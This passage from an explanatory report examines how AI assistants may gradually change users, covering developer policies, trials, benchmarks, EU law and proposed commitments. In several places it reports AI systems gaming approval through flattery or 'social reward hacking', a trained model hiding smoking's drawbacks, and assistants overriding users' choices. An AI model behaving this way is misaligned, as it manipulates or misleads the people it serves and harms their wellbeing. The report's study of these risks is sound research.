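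OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the app is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think it through, not give an answer. But the company also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and hopes that the people ChatGPT helps will subscribe. People can also come back daily out of habit, so daily return is ambiguous evidence of usefulness.

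OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In October 2025 it added a section on real-world ties, which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells its models to respect users' freedom and not to pursue an agenda of their own. These instructions are hard to follow together when a user says they want no company except ChatGPT's.

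Google DeepMind's fullest statement on the subject is a research paper, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), not a product policy. The paper treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much at another's expense. For example, it might put Google's revenue ahead of the user's interests, or help the user in a way that harms other people.

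### Aligning an assistant with someone who is changing

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the trial of warm and cold assistants, and her colleagues proposed a more specific target in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Developers usually ask whether a system does what its user wants, but Kirk and colleagues point out that the user's wants and perceptions change over a long relationship, partly because of the system. Socioaffective alignment concerns how the system behaves within that relationship.

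They most want to prevent "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as affection or praise to earn higher ratings or longer conversations, and this harms the user's long-term wellbeing. They base their account of wellbeing on a psychological theory that people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence and close ties with others. A developer with this aim would care whether Joan can still write a hard letter alone and still talks to Carol, as well as whether she liked today's reply.

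The needs can conflict. If the assistant insists on rehearsing a phone call when Joan asked for a draft, it may build her competence and bring her closer to her brother, but it overrides her choice. Kirk and colleagues describe such dilemmas without offering a formula for settling them, and there probably isn't one. The target also leaves out part of what might change in Joan, since someone can feel free, capable and loved while treating other people badly.

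### Which design choices have evidence behind them

**Asking before answering.** OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT would soon ask more questions about high-stakes personal decisions, but gave no test results. Rahman and colleagues found that even neutral chats influenced people, so withholding a verdict doesn't prevent influence. No trial has tested whether months of such questions would help people like Ruth get better at apologising without help.

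**Leaving a step to the user.** The evidence for this is better, though it isn't about moral skills. In the Turkish maths trial, a chatbot that gave hints avoided the loss of learning seen with the ordinary one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 people on decisions about food, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These groups followed the AI's mistakes less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, people liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard, who probably needed less help to begin with.

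**Referring users to other people.** Anthropic wants Claude to direct people with suicidal thoughts to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. For more ordinary troubles, Askell and colleagues ask it to support the user while showing that it cares whether they have other support. They oppose a fixed rule that Claude must always recommend professional help, because they think such a rule might teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the user.

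The trial by Zhao and colleagues shows that people ask each other for help when they can't ask an AI. None of the trials in this report tested whether people would also do so because an AI suggested it. A developer could test this by having the assistant sometimes ask, "Is there someone who knows your brother?" and then checking whether people contact their friends more.

**Reducing flattery** is the best-tested choice. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a neutral assistant left people slightly more satisfied with their social contact than a sycophantic one did. Developers can also measure flattery directly. Anthropic examined a random sample of a million conversations, found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and compared how often Claude gave excessive praise or validation on different topics. It used the findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.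 Such measurements can show that replies improved, but a developer would have to follow users to learn whether they were better off. Clear flattery is already rare in conversations with Claude, so removing the rest may help the average user very little.

**Limits on memory.** Limiting an assistant's memory would probably do little to reduce attachment, since memory made little difference to it in the trials. Profiles of the user increase inappropriate agreement, so a developer might keep them out of conversations about quarrels. But an assistant with no memory can't detect repeated concerns, such as a user asking about her brother nine times in a month.

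**Break reminders.** Since August 2025, ChatGPT has interrupted long sessions with a message suggesting a break. Users can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI published no results when it announced the feature. The reminder could help someone who chats until three in the morning, but Joan would rarely see it, because she makes hundreds of short visits over the year.

Time may also be the wrong thing to limit, though the evidence is all correlational. Minutes of use had almost no relation to wellbeing among users of the Claude app, and Faisal reports that heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, however, heavier users did worse. The MIT Media Lab reports that people who become attached easily and people who saw the AI as a friend also did worse.

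**Usage reviews.** Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (July 2026) announced a dashboard that summarises what a person has used Claude for over the past one, three, six or twelve months. Users can set quiet hours or schedule a reminder to take a break, and can dismiss both. The dashboard occasionally shows questions, such as what the user wants to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster.

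That question suits Joan's problem better than a timer does. A yearly view could show her that she had 27 conversations about her family when she remembers five. But the review shows sensitive conversations only in outline, and according to Anthropic it needs memory switched on and isn't available on the company's Team or Enterprise plans. If Joan's firm pays for her account, she may not get a review. The launch announcement includes no trial results, and the failure of warnings about biased writing assistants suggests that seeing a pattern may not be enough to change it.

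### Friction, paternalism and profit

Many people who ask for a draft know what they want and are competent writers, so a question about their feelings gets in their way. flarecollective, a personal newsletter, reports that 11.7% of the people in Anthropic's large interview study worried that AI was too restricted. Advice to call someone would be useless to one participant, who talks to an AI at three in the morning, when his wife is asleep and his psychologist is unavailable. The newsletter quotes him as saying, "It doesn’t replace human contact, but it helps me buy some time."

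The more often friction occurs, the more annoying it is. If an assistant asked Joan one question before each message about relationships or herself, she would face about one question a fortnight, and none when she wrote about invoices. Some friction seems to help. Researchers at Stanford, whose work Anthropic (2026) summarises, found that misunderstandings between people and Claude often led people to clarify what they meant and get a better result. However, those people were fixing a request they cared about. If the assistant asks a question on principle, they may just learn to skip it.

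The paternalism objection is harder to answer. A developer that favors phone calls over messages, or independence over convenience, is choosing how people should live. The most promising reply is to let users set the goals. Suppose Joan says in January that she wants to learn to say no to her brother kindly without help. When she asks for a draft in October, the assistant can remind her of that, offer to rehearse the call, and write the draft if she still wants it. Joan chose this goal and can change it at any time. Limits that people set for themselves also worked in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

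But settings help only the people who use them. People who open a usage dashboard are probably already more deliberate than average, and Anthropic's survey found the least deliberate use among its youngest users. Asking everyone once, in an ordinary conversation, would reach more people than a page in the settings menu. The developer would still have to choose a default, which would matter for those who ignored the question.

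Companies also gain when people use their products. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* reports critics' view that a page listing everything Claude does for someone is a clever way to keep them hooked. The design partly supports this view, because Anthropic includes tips on using Claude more effectively in the same usage review and invites people to discuss their reliance on Claude with Claude.

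A company that charges a flat monthly fee has less incentive to encourage heavy use than critics imply. Each message adds to its costs, so it has little reason to want a subscriber to send fifty messages when five would do. But it has a strong reason to keep subscribers from cancelling. A feature that makes them less dependent could lead some to cancel, so outsiders should want to see trial results before they trust the feature.

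### Scoring support for agency and flourishing

Benchmarks cost less to run than trials. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores assistants on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the test messages and mark the replies. Overall, the assistants tested gave low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models had the highest total score but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation. This could be the same conflict found in the constitution, since a model that urges people to learn or to look after themselves is more likely to press values on them.

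The Flourishing AI Benchmark, released in 2025 by the technology company Gloo, covers seven areas of life, including relationships, character, money and faith. It combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, so a high score in one area can't fully make up for a low score in another. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would get about 66, compared with 79 for an ordinary average. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. Users will disagree about whether including faith makes the benchmark more complete or less acceptable, and such disagreement is hard to avoid in any score for a good life.

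Scoring replies one at a time can miss slow effects because the right reply depends on what came before, which the judge doesn't see. Writing a difficult message for Joan is helpful the first time but may be a disservice the hundredth time, even if the two drafts are equally good.

A slight lean is also invisible in one reply. Suppose an assistant should mention money before family in half of its replies about relatives, but does so in 55%. Among 100 replies, the lean would add about 5 to the expected count of 50, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 5. Among 10,000 replies, the lean would add about 500, while chance typically moves the count by about 50. A developer could therefore detect the lean easily by pooling replies, but would still have to study people to find out whether it had changed them.

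### Whether EU law covers slow change

The EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but the ban probably doesn't cover most slow, unintended changes in users. It applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The developer doesn't have to intend the harm, because the ban covers techniques that have this effect as well as those that aim for it. The European Commission's guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for example by exploiting human feedback. The ban might therefore cover a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to hide the drawbacks of smoking. But if Joan grows less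 patient after a year of honest but slightly one-sided replies, it would be hard to identify a banned technique, an impaired decision or a significant harm. The case against a developer would be stronger if it had seen the effect in its own data and kept the feature that caused it.

### What a developer could commit to now

A developer could start by tracking what happens to users as well as how they rate replies. Anthropic already estimates how many conversations could distort users' judgement, and reports that the rate is rising. To find out how the assistant affects people, the company would also need a comparison group. With users' consent, it could randomly give some of them a version that leaves more steps to the user, then survey all participants for a year.

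Large developers can detect effects too small for university researchers to detect. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people per group (15.7/0.02², by the earlier formula). If only 5% of those invited answered every survey, the developer would have to invite about 785,000 people per group, which is less than 0.2% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in early 2025. The 5% who answered might not be typical, so the developer should also compare usage records for everyone who consented.

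Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build long-term measures into training. But a model trained to make people agree more strongly with "I feel capable" might learn to reassure them, much as models learn to flatter when developers reward approval. Until the measures are harder to game, it seems safer to use them only to test finished models.

Tracking does little good if nobody has decided what would count as a bad result. OpenAI, for instance, had no sycophancy test that could have stopped its April 2025 update. A developer could publish thresholds beforehand, such as these invented ones:

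| Outcome after six months | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with friends and family | Down by 0.05 standard deviations compared with the other version | Withdraw or redesign the feature responsible |
| Writing or planning without the assistant | Down by 0.10 | Make the version that leaves more steps to the user the default |
| Value priorities | Any shift of 0.05, in either direction | Publish the result and ask users whether they want the change |

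With 39,000 people in each group, an estimate of 0.05 would have a range of roughly 0.036 to 0.064, so a developer couldn't easily dismiss it as chance. The last row needs a different response because people disagree about which values should matter more, and a company that automatically reversed every shift would be deciding this for its users.

Outside researchers also need to be able to check the results. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations. Its contracts let them publish findings inconvenient for the company, although it could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and advice on misuse. The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received only the categories and percentages. This protected users but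 made Claude's mistakes hard to catch.

Percentages from two months of conversations can't show how any one person changed. To help measure that, a developer could let willing users share their history with outside researchers and link it to repeated surveys and to tasks done without AI. People in Europe can already donate their data, as they did for Karnam and colleagues. If developers made this easy and agreed not to control publication, researchers could compare a person's requests and ability to work without AI in January with those in December.
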